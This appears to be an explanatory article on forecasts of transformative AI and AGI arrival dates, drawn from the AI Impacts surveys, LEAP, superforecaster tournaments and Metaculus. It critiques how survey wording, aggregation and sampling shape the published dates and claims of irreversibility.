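# Forecasts of transformative AI by 2050 and claims that society's path will become irreversible

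## What is being forecast and what is being claimed

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will change society about as deeply as farming and industry once did. Researchers, professional forecasters and economists produce them. People who want new laws, research money or a pause in development often add that the change will be permanent. The result is a deadline claim, which runs roughly like this: AI will transform society by year X, society's course is then fixed, so we must act before year Y. Some writers name a period, such as a thousand days, instead of a year.

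A deadline claim combines four claims. The first is that AI of a certain kind will arrive by a certain date. The second is that it will have a certain effect on society. The third is that after some point nobody will be able to undo that effect. The fourth is that some action would improve the outcome if people took it before that point, but would do little or nothing afterward. Each of the first three can be true while the next is false. A technology can arrive on schedule and change little, or it can change a great deal in ways that later generations can still alter. A change can also become permanent even if nobody ever had a useful way to steer it.

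The chance that the whole sentence is right is therefore the chance of the first claim, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, all four together are about 41% likely. A 41% chance can still justify precautions, since people sensibly insure houses against fires that are far less likely. But even strong evidence for an arrival date supports only one of the four claims, and the other three still need to be argued for.

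### What is supposed to arrive

The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it to explain the grants of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was about to make AI risk a priority. Roughly, he meant AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed one that AI could meet in any of three ways. First, AI systems could become able to do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition. Second, they could become able to do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages. Third, a technology that is itself AI, such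 as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of such a transition.

Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Its chart of six measures of human welfare and power showed a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers apply the term "transformative AI" to a smaller change, comparable to the one brought by electricity or the internal combustion engine. The statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ranks electricity as a technology of the century, one level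 below agriculture, a technology of the millennium. Someone who expects "transformative AI by 2040" in the electricity sense is forecasting a much milder change than Karnofsky's definition implies.

Survey researchers have mostly asked about abilities, which are easier to define than effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were to set aside work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to follow the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

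Survey respondents expect HLMI decades before FAOL, although the two definitions look nearly equivalent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that in the latest round of the survey, the even-odds date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and HLMI should come no earlier than FAOL. Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents reverse this order. They guess that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task", or may answer about what employers would adopt instead of what is feasible. A survey date for machines outdoing people at everything therefore depends on the question's wording, which can shift the date by half a century.

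Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. The most relevant one here comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor. The benchmark is human performance in 2025. The panelists forecast whether and when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, which is slightly different from forecasting whether and when it will exist.

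Looser definitions give very different answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) described a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. AGI there meant a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. Even the definition of HLMI has shifted. In 2016, Karnofsky quoted a version that required a machine only to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human.

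An insurance claims adjuster reads policies, interviews claimants by phone, estimates repair costs and writes reports, and about once a week she climbs onto a damaged roof. Suppose a company sells a system that outperforms nine in ten adjusters on 93% of the desk work but costs three times an adjuster's wage. For this job, the system meets LEAP's definition of AGI. It doesn't meet the definition of HLMI, because it can't climb onto roofs, falls short on the remaining 7% of the desk work, and costs more than an adjuster. It doesn't meet the definition of FAOL either, because nobody could yet automate the whole occupation for less than an adjuster's wage.

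Suppose a later version, with a robot attached, does everything she does for half the money. Her job then no longer prevents HLMI or FAOL from being reached, even if no insurer has bought the machine. Society has not changed yet, so this is not transformative AI in Karnofsky's first sense, although AI that could do the same for most of the world's jobs would meet his second. He acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. AI that speeds up research in two or three important sciences might also transform the world before any machine can do the adjuster's job.

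AI may be able to do a job long before it is widely used to do it, so a forecast of when AI will arrive doesn't show when society will change unless it accounts for this delay. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the delay the "diffusion gap" and defines it as the time from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. The post estimates a 50% chance that the gap is under ten years and a 25% chance that it is under three. These estimates are one writer's judgment.

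### How to read the date

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over years, and a single date is one point on it. The following invented example shows one forecaster's beliefs about an AI milestone.

| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance by the end of the period | Chance by the end of the period, supposing it happens before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2035 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
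| 2036–2045 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 2046–2060 | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 2061–2099 | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 20% | | |

If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2053. The quartiles, the years by which the chance reaches 25% and 75%, are 2038 and 2090, which are 15 years before the median and 37 years after it. This lopsidedness is common because there is a limit to how early an event can happen but almost none to how long it can be delayed. The median is a poor guide to when precautions should be ready. This forecaster sees a 10% chance of the milestone by the end of 2030, so anyone who wanted a 90% chance of being prepared in time would have to be ready by then, more than two decades before the median.

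The last column of the table shows the forecast for when the milestone will arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its median is 2045, eight years earlier than the unconditional median, even though both come from the same forecast. This conditional median is the year by which the unconditional probability reaches *q*/2, where *q* is the probability that the event happens within the stated period at all. If *q* is 80%, the conditional median is the year by which the event has a 40% chance of having happened.

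This correction matters for the often-quoted date of 2050. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Multiplying these gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so a headline that experts think AGI is as likely as not by then would overstate their view. The 40% is approximate because the two figures are medians of separate answers and may not describe any one expert. The HLMI dates are also conditional, since respondents are asked to assume that science continues without major disruption. A forecaster who thinks a large war or a long ban is possible should put the unconditional date later.

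Surveys also have to combine many people's forecasts into one. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set, and averaged the curves. The published date is when the average curve crosses 50%, which can be a date that hardly any respondent believes in. If half the respondents were sure of the 2030s and the other half were sure of the next century, the average would cross 50% somewhere between the two periods.

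### What it means for a course to be fixed

The third claim usually rests on the word "irreversible", which even scientists who use it regularly seldom define. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed environmental research that relies on the idea and found no explicit definition in 74.7% of the articles. Some authors meant that a change was permanent, others only that recovery would take longer than the timescale they cared about.

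A change can be persistent, costly to reverse, slow to reverse or irreversible, and these are different conditions. It is persistent if it lasts, whether or not anyone could change it. A family that has eaten dinner at seven for thirty years could eat at eight tomorrow. It is costly to reverse if people can undo it but lose money by doing so, as when a couple sell a house they regret buying and lose the fees and taxes. It is slow to reverse if undoing it takes a long time, even if it costs little. A gardener who fells an old oak can plant an acorn the same day, but the new tree won't grow as large within the gardener's lifetime. It is irreversible if no amount of money or time can restore what was lost, such as the only copy of a letter that has been burned.

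"Lock-in", the usual term in writing about AI, means that some feature of society is very likely to persist for a long time and is very hard, though not necessarily impossible, to change. "Path dependence" is a weaker condition, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events, so small early differences can have large, lasting effects. People may or may not be able to change course afterwards.

Climate science uses "irreversible" in a technical sense that is far from the everyday one. According to The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has called a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes significantly longer than the change itself took. By that standard, felling an oak is irreversible, and so is any social change that takes five years to arrive and fifty to fade. The definition does not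 apply cleanly to societies, because it concerns recovery by natural processes, and societies mostly reverse changes on purpose, through repeal, revolt or reform.

A definition of irreversibility for societies has to say for whom a change is irreversible. In *Irreversible Social Change*, Pols and Romijn (2013) call a change irreversible for a given party when three conditions hold: its effects can be expected to last for that party's lifetime or longer; the party neither has nor can acquire the means to undo them; and the change destroys something the party has reason to regard as irreplaceable, or creates something with no functional equivalent. A new law can therefore be irreversible for the minority that suffers under it but reversible for the government that passed it. When Tanzania's government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years, the country could expect to get the land back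 one day, but the farmers who had worked it could not. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible only when all of humanity together could not undo it, as when a language dies with its last speaker.

Deadline claims about AI generally have to mean this last kind, or something close to it, because "too late" is meant to apply to everyone. Evidence that a change would be irreversible for some workers or some countries is serious, but it does not support the larger claim.

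The idea of transformative AI already implies some permanence. Karnofsky chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions as his benchmark partly because he thought they had changed civilization permanently. But the world stayed industrial while its governments, working hours and family sizes kept changing, so a transition can be permanent without its form being fixed. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's note on the term suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. If AI follows that pattern, the point of no return would come before the effects are obvious, and people who waited to see them would act too late. This possibility is probably the best reason to take deadline claims seriously, but it also makes them hard to check, because a lack of visible change would not be evidence against them.

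### Which evidence bears on which claim

Evidence on the arrival of transformative AI comes from surveys of researchers, forecasting panels and timeline models, which calculate a date from trends in computing power or measured ability. Evidence on its effect comes from economic studies and forecasts of growth and employment. Evidence on the point of no return comes from historical cases in which societies left a path or failed to, and from theoretical arguments about what advanced AI would make possible. The fourth claim has the least support. Campaigns and experiments can show whether a deadline moves people to act, but whether acting would help, and would help more now than later, depends on the action.

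Most of the measured evidence concerns the first claim. Pollsters who have asked about permanence have tended to combine it with something else in a single question. AI Impacts asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 researchers and experts, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarized the results. That poll also included a date, asking about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. A respondent who answers 5% to either question has given one number for several claims. Extinction is irreversible on any definition, but whether a loss of control would be is disputed, and both questions are worded as if it would be.

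## Surveys of AI researchers

Since at least 2009, AI researchers have answered surveys about when transformative AI, variously defined, will arrive. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best known of the early surveys in 2012 and 2013. Their respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between about 2040 and 2050. Those dates are similar to those in the newest surveys, but they are for the older definition that Karnofsky quoted, which is easier to meet because it requires only typical human performance in most professions.

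### The AI Impacts series

Most of the dates people now quote come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times with largely the same questions.

| Round | Respondents | Year of a 50% chance of HLMI | Year of a 50% chance of FAOL | Approximate chance of HLMI by 2050 | Approximate chance of FAOL by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 41% | 18% |
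| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 40% | 13% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 54% | 18% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 63% | 22% |

The dates for the first three rounds come from the survey team's own paper. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which went out in December 2024. The results appeared in September 2026. The dates and response figures for that round come second-hand from Portfolio, a Hungarian business site. Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. The difference looks like rounding, since Grace and colleagues describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years away in one place and as 2060 in another.

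The two right-hand columns are interpolated from the 50% years. They assume a constant hazard rate, meaning that if the event has not happened yet, its chance of happening in the next year is always the same. If the 50% year is *m* years after the survey, the chance that the event happens within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). In the 2023 round, *m* was 24 for HLMI and 2050 was 27 years away, which gives a 54% chance of HLMI by 2050.

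The assumption is crude, but it can be checked against three published figures. The averaged curves reached a 10% chance of HLMI in 2029 (2022 round) and 2027 (2023 round), and a 10% chance of FAOL in 2037 (2023 round). The formula gives 2028, 2027 and 2037. It is least reliable for HLMI in the 2024 round, because 2050 is well past the midpoint. Respondents who expect HLMI soon have placed most of their probability before then, so the remaining probability comes mainly from those who expect it late. The real curve therefore probably climbs more slowly than the formula, which makes about 60% a better estimate than 63%.

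All of these figures depend on curves that AI Impacts fitted to individual answers and then averaged. The team used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters, start at zero on the day of the survey and always rise toward 100%. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within twenty and 30% within forty. Nobody asked her when the chance will reach 50%, and she may believe it never will. Her fitted curve will still reach 50% at some date, and it is included in the average.

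Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the data for AI Impacts and pointed out that both the fitting and the averaging require several judgment calls. His preferred chart shows the median respondent and the middle half of the answers. Someone reposted extracts from his report on the forum LessWrong under the title *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* and offered a bet to people who expect AI much sooner than the median expert does.

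The 2016 round gives some idea of how much a forecast can depend on the way answers are summarized. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance of FAOL, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The median for a 50% chance corresponds to 2116, while the averaged curve for the same round crosses 50% in 2136. Part of that twenty-year difference may come from the wording of the questions, since the medians seem to cover only respondents who were asked for years, not those who were asked for probabilities.

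### Two dates for nearly the same event

The HLMI and FAOL dates differ in every round, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no respondent had to give inconsistent answers. But differences in who answered can't explain gaps this large, so something about the questions must cause them.

One possible explanation for the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts is the questions respondents answered beforehand. The survey first asked the FAOL group when machines could take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to think of an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and to estimate a date for that too. It asked about all occupations only after that. A respondent who had just answered 2090 for judges, for example, could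 hardly give an earlier year for all occupations together. The HLMI group went straight to "every task", with no prompt to look for the hardest one.

This explanation fits the evidence well but doesn't settle which answer is better. Thinking of the hardest case might correct a careless first impression, but it might also make people focus on one unusual job and a date they have more or less made up.

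A second possible explanation is that only the HLMI question assumed science would continue without major disruption. This condition could account for some of the gap, but surely not most of it. If HLMI and FAOL were the same event, and the condition alone explained why one got a chance of about 60% by 2050 and the other about 22%, respondents would have to expect war or some other disaster to prevent the event in nearly two-thirds of the futures in which it would otherwise have happened by then, and few people who plan their careers around AI research can believe that.

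Grace and colleagues also made a third estimate by asking the question indirectly. Researchers said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered half the distance in ten years, it would cover the other half in ten more at the same speed. In the 2023 round, the median projection of this kind was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL.

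This calculation gives some support to the earlier date, but it concerns single areas, and the slowest area determines when machines can do everything. It also assumes that the last stretch is no harder than the first. However, it ignores acceleration, which could bring the date forward. In 2023, 60% of respondents reported that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17% said the first half.

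Writers can therefore cite the same survey accurately to say that AI researchers expect machines to surpass us by 2042, or that they don't expect it until 2098. Eight years of progress in AI, from 2016 to 2024, moved the HLMI date by 19 years, about a third of the gap between those two dates. Giving only one of the dates leaves out the larger part of the uncertainty.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

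A smaller wording effect appears in every round that AI Impacts has published in detail. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed years and estimated the chance of HLMI within ten years, twenty years and some longer period. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same probability curve in either format.

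Half of the sample gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group consistently implied later dates. In the 2023 round, its 50% point for HLMI was 2057, 34 years away, compared with 2040, 17 years away, for the second group. Under the constant-hazard formula, these dates imply a chance of HLMI by 2050 of about 42% for the first group and about 67% for the second.

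The published 2047 combines answers to two forms of the question, one asking for a number of years and the other for a percentage. If AI Impacts had used only one form, the published date would have been seven to ten years earlier or later. The difference may arise because "in how many years" presupposes that the event will happen, while asking for a percentage may lead respondents to give small numbers. Whatever the reason, changing the form of the question doubles the forecast time until the event, so the forecasts do not reflect very firm beliefs.

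The effect doesn't fully explain the drop between 2022 and 2023. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years the combined sample gave in 2022. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities form, the change in the HLMI date was also far too large to attribute to chance (*p* = .0001).

### Who answers

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2022 these venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 they have also included three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. Authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the expansion alone probably had little effect on the results.

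For the 2023 round, AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of those on its list. It first wrote to two random groups of 1,003 and offered payment to only one. After comparing how many replied, it decided to offer everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

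A low response rate matters if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. Someone who thinks human-level AI is close might be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, but so might someone who is tired of hearing that claim. If the 15% who replied in 2023 gave an average 54% chance of HLMI by 2050, the average over everyone invited could be anywhere from 8% to 93%, depending on what the other 85% think. Neither extreme is plausible, but confidence in the 54% figure has to rest on evidence about who replied.

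In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods, though she accepts that the short write-up of the 2022 round may have contributed to them. According to the 2023 paper, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but those with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. AI Impacts reports that seniority made little difference to how many respondents feared an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether seniority affected forecasts of when HLMI will arrive.

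Payment probably helps too, since $50 gives people with no strong views a reason to reply. These checks make a large distortion less likely, but they can't detect a difference in opinion between two researchers with the same job, seniority and nationality if only one of them opened the email.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. The overall forecast therefore depends partly on the mix of countries in the sample, and it could shift as the field's membership changes, even if no one changed their mind.

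The survey team thinks the 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the team uses to find participants. This may be the most serious gap, since these researchers see unreleased systems months before anyone else. The heads of the leading companies expect much faster progress than the median outside expert, so if their staff share these views, having too few of them in the sample probably makes the published dates later. But company staff also have shares, salaries and reputations that depend on rapid progress, so a sample full of them would also be biased.

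The other weakness of the newest figures is their age. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results only became available 21 months later. Between the two previous surveys, in the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the HLMI date moved by 13 years. The 2042 figure therefore reflects opinion at the end of 2024, and the same people might well give a different year today.

The Cybernews poll, from October 2026, is more recent but much smaller. Playtech reports that 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, a total of 66%. Another 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it.

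These numbers seem to imply a date much earlier than 2042, but that poll used a looser definition of AGI, which requires neither a robot nor a low price. They are also shares of respondents, not probabilities. If two-thirds of a group think something is slightly more likely than not, the group's average forecast can still be below 50%.

In the same poll, 52.4% answered that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives the corresponding share for superintelligence, AI well beyond the best human experts, as 69.6%. The 52.4% and the 66% who said AGI is here or close add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must hold both views. They may be right, but their forecast could slip by decades if the breakthrough doesn't come.

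### From a profession's beliefs to a date

Surveys of AI researchers measure what the profession believes. More respondents make that measurement more precise, which is easy to mistake for greater certainty about when transformative AI will arrive. The margin of error around the averaged curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample, not a convergence of opinion, and individual researchers still disagreed enormously.

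The record across survey rounds gives reasons to doubt that AI researchers are good at forecasting AI. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved by one year, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Then, within about sixteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Large revisions are sensible after large surprises, but a shift of that size means that either researchers in 2022 had badly underestimated their field's upcoming progress or researchers in 2023 overreacted to one impressive product, and the survey results don't show which.

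Forecasts for narrower tasks are more useful here because many of them can be checked soon. The 2023 survey asked when AI would feasibly be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The averaged forecast gave all but six tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Tasks with at least a 50% chance by 2028 included building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help.

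For the 32 tasks that also appeared in the 2022 survey, the forecast dates moved one year earlier on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Respondents in the later rounds gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 concrete tasks that go back to that survey, even as they gave earlier dates for the more distant and abstract goal of HLMI. The task list may explain some of this, since the team kept every old task, including any it would have judged already achieved. Still, it is hard to see how a single well-informed view of the pace of progress could explain both shifts.

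The surveys are still useful. Researchers know which problems have resisted effort and which have recently been solved, and a policymaker who ignored them would need a better-informed source. A large share of the profession gives HLMI even odds within about twenty years, so the idea should not be dismissed as fantasy. Its arrival by 2050 is far from certain, however, since about 40% of the probability in the latest round falls after that year, and nearly 80% does under the other question. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. AI Impacts invited them because of their published papers and did not ask for a record of accurate predictions.

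## Forecasting panels, tournaments and prediction platforms

Some forecasting projects record who has been right. Their organizers question the same people repeatedly, define in advance what counts as a yes, and score the answers once they know the outcome. People who answer a one-off survey usually never learn how far off they were.

The rules for deciding a question's outcome, which forecasters call its "resolution", can be strict. In LEAP's ninth wave of questions, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after that wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The institute explained in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) that this did not count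 because Anthropic had already released the models. Strict rules stop forecasters from claiming afterwards that they were nearly right, but they also tie each forecast to the question's exact wording, which does not always match what a reader cares about.

The scores show skill over short periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters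 could 60 days ahead. However, 300 days is about 3% of the time left until the end of 2050, and the million questions ran for hours to years rather than decades.

### LEAP's date for AGI

LEAP has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Participants answer a new set of questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes this process in detail.

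In the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, their median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

Multiplying by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Another 20% falls between 2065 and 2100, and the last 20% is for later or never. The chance reaches 50% halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives about 40% by 2047.

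The accuracy of these products depends on whether panelists who give high answers to one question also give high answers to the other. Suppose a panel consists of an economist, a programmer and a diplomat. The economist gives AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, a 90% chance of coming by 2050. The programmer answers 80% and 30%, and the diplomat 40% and 50%. The panel's medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 86%, 24% and 20%, so the true median is 24%.

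If the programmer and the diplomat swapped their answers about 2050, the true median would be exactly 40%, because the three would then be in the same order on both questions. Real panelists' answers are probably closer to that pattern, since people who expect AGI soon tend to be more confident that it will come at all. The 40% figure is therefore unlikely to be far from the panel's true median, though it could easily be off by a few points.

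LEAP also offers some evidence on whether surveys give dates that are too late because they include too few AI company staff. In its first three waves, the institute compared forecasts about AI progress from computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, against about 5% expected by chance. But just 20 of the panel's industry members worked for the five leading companies the institute named, so the comparisons could have missed a difference confined to those companies.

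The institute has since published two more waves, the ninth on risks and the tenth on benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which ended on 7 July 2026 and included forecasts of life expectancy and growth under slow and rapid AI progress. Neither wave's highlights include a new date for AGI, so the spring figures appear to be the latest.

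### A panel that judges its own questions

No outside authority can settle whether AGI exists, so the institute has its own panel decide. This lets the institute reward accurate forecasts, but it also affects the dates people give. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years should answer 2050. The institute has planned waves only through 2028, so it is unclear who would be voting by then.

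A similar rule led to a mistake in LEAP's first published results. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at that time. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

In November 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, criticized this reading because a predicted share of the vote isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Similarly, one panelist could answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance of a world so transformed that everyone picks "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Another could give the same answer because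 he is certain that the evidence will be muddled and that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" whatever happens, which means he sees no chance that most of the panel will pick it.

A co-author of the white paper defended the choice to have the panel decide, but agreed that the results needed clearer wording. By 2 December, the institute had changed its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI figures from the eighth wave don't have this problem, because panelists gave the probability of a yes-or-no event.

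The post also criticized the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, and the list may have raised their expectations. The white paper's author replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That reply clarifies how to read the options but doesn't rule out that the list influenced the answers. The institute could measure that effect only by giving some panelists a different list.

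Wording can matter this much. In a 2023 survey by the institute, according to the same post, respondents' median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a related objection to the institute's blog post summarizing its fifth wave, about when AI would beat superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment thought the post made superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. The company has a stake because it sells superforecasters' work, but anyone who quotes a LEAP headline would do well to read the survey question it is based on.

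### The 2022 tournament

Before LEAP, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams for four months and tried to persuade one another. They made their final forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI dates with the institute, gives these medians for the chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists:

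| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

In 2022, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2050 about half the probability that LEAP's superforecasters gave AGI by 2047 less than four years later. Their probabilities for AGI this century were close, at 75% and 80% respectively, so superforecasters seem to have changed their minds much more about when AGI will come than about whether it will. The comparison is rough because the people and the definition of AGI were different. The experts' 2022 figure for 2050 was slightly higher than LEAP's 40%, but at most 15 people answered, so the difference is not evidence that experts have become more skeptical.

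Tournament participants also forecast when an AI system would be able to pass a list of tests, such as a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine and learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

In a follow-up survey with more demanding definitions, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or change the world just as profoundly. They gave a 3.8% chance that, in some year by 2070, world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. Most of them could imagine Bostrom declaring that AGI had arrived without such rapid economic growth, so quoting their 20.5% for 2050 as a forecast of transformative AI would badly misrepresent them.

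Forecasters with good track records also disagreed. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group that had done well in earlier forecasting competitions, gave AGI a 63% chance by 2050, three times the superforecasters' figure from the tournament. Some of the difference may be due to ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts and to Samotsvety's definition of AGI, which was based on a conversation test.

### Metaculus

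Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a scored record. It has had two questions about AGI open since 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Both concern the public announcement of a single software system that can meet fixed criteria. The criteria for the second, harder question include a two-hour adversarial conversation in which judges can send text, images and audio, according to the rules reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Neither question covers AI's effects on society or whether AI can do most jobs.

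In October 2022, the median forecasts were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. The later figures below come from saved copies of the site.

| Question | Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Years from forecast to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, December 2024 | December 2026 | September 2025 – October 2029 | 2.0 |
| | Metaculus, July 2025 | May 2027 | December 2025 – May 2030 | 1.8 |
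| | Metaculus, April 2026 | April 2028 | | 2.0 |
| | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | | 2.1 |
| General AI | Metaculus, February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 | 5.1 |
| | Metaculus, August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 – December 2041 | 6.9 |
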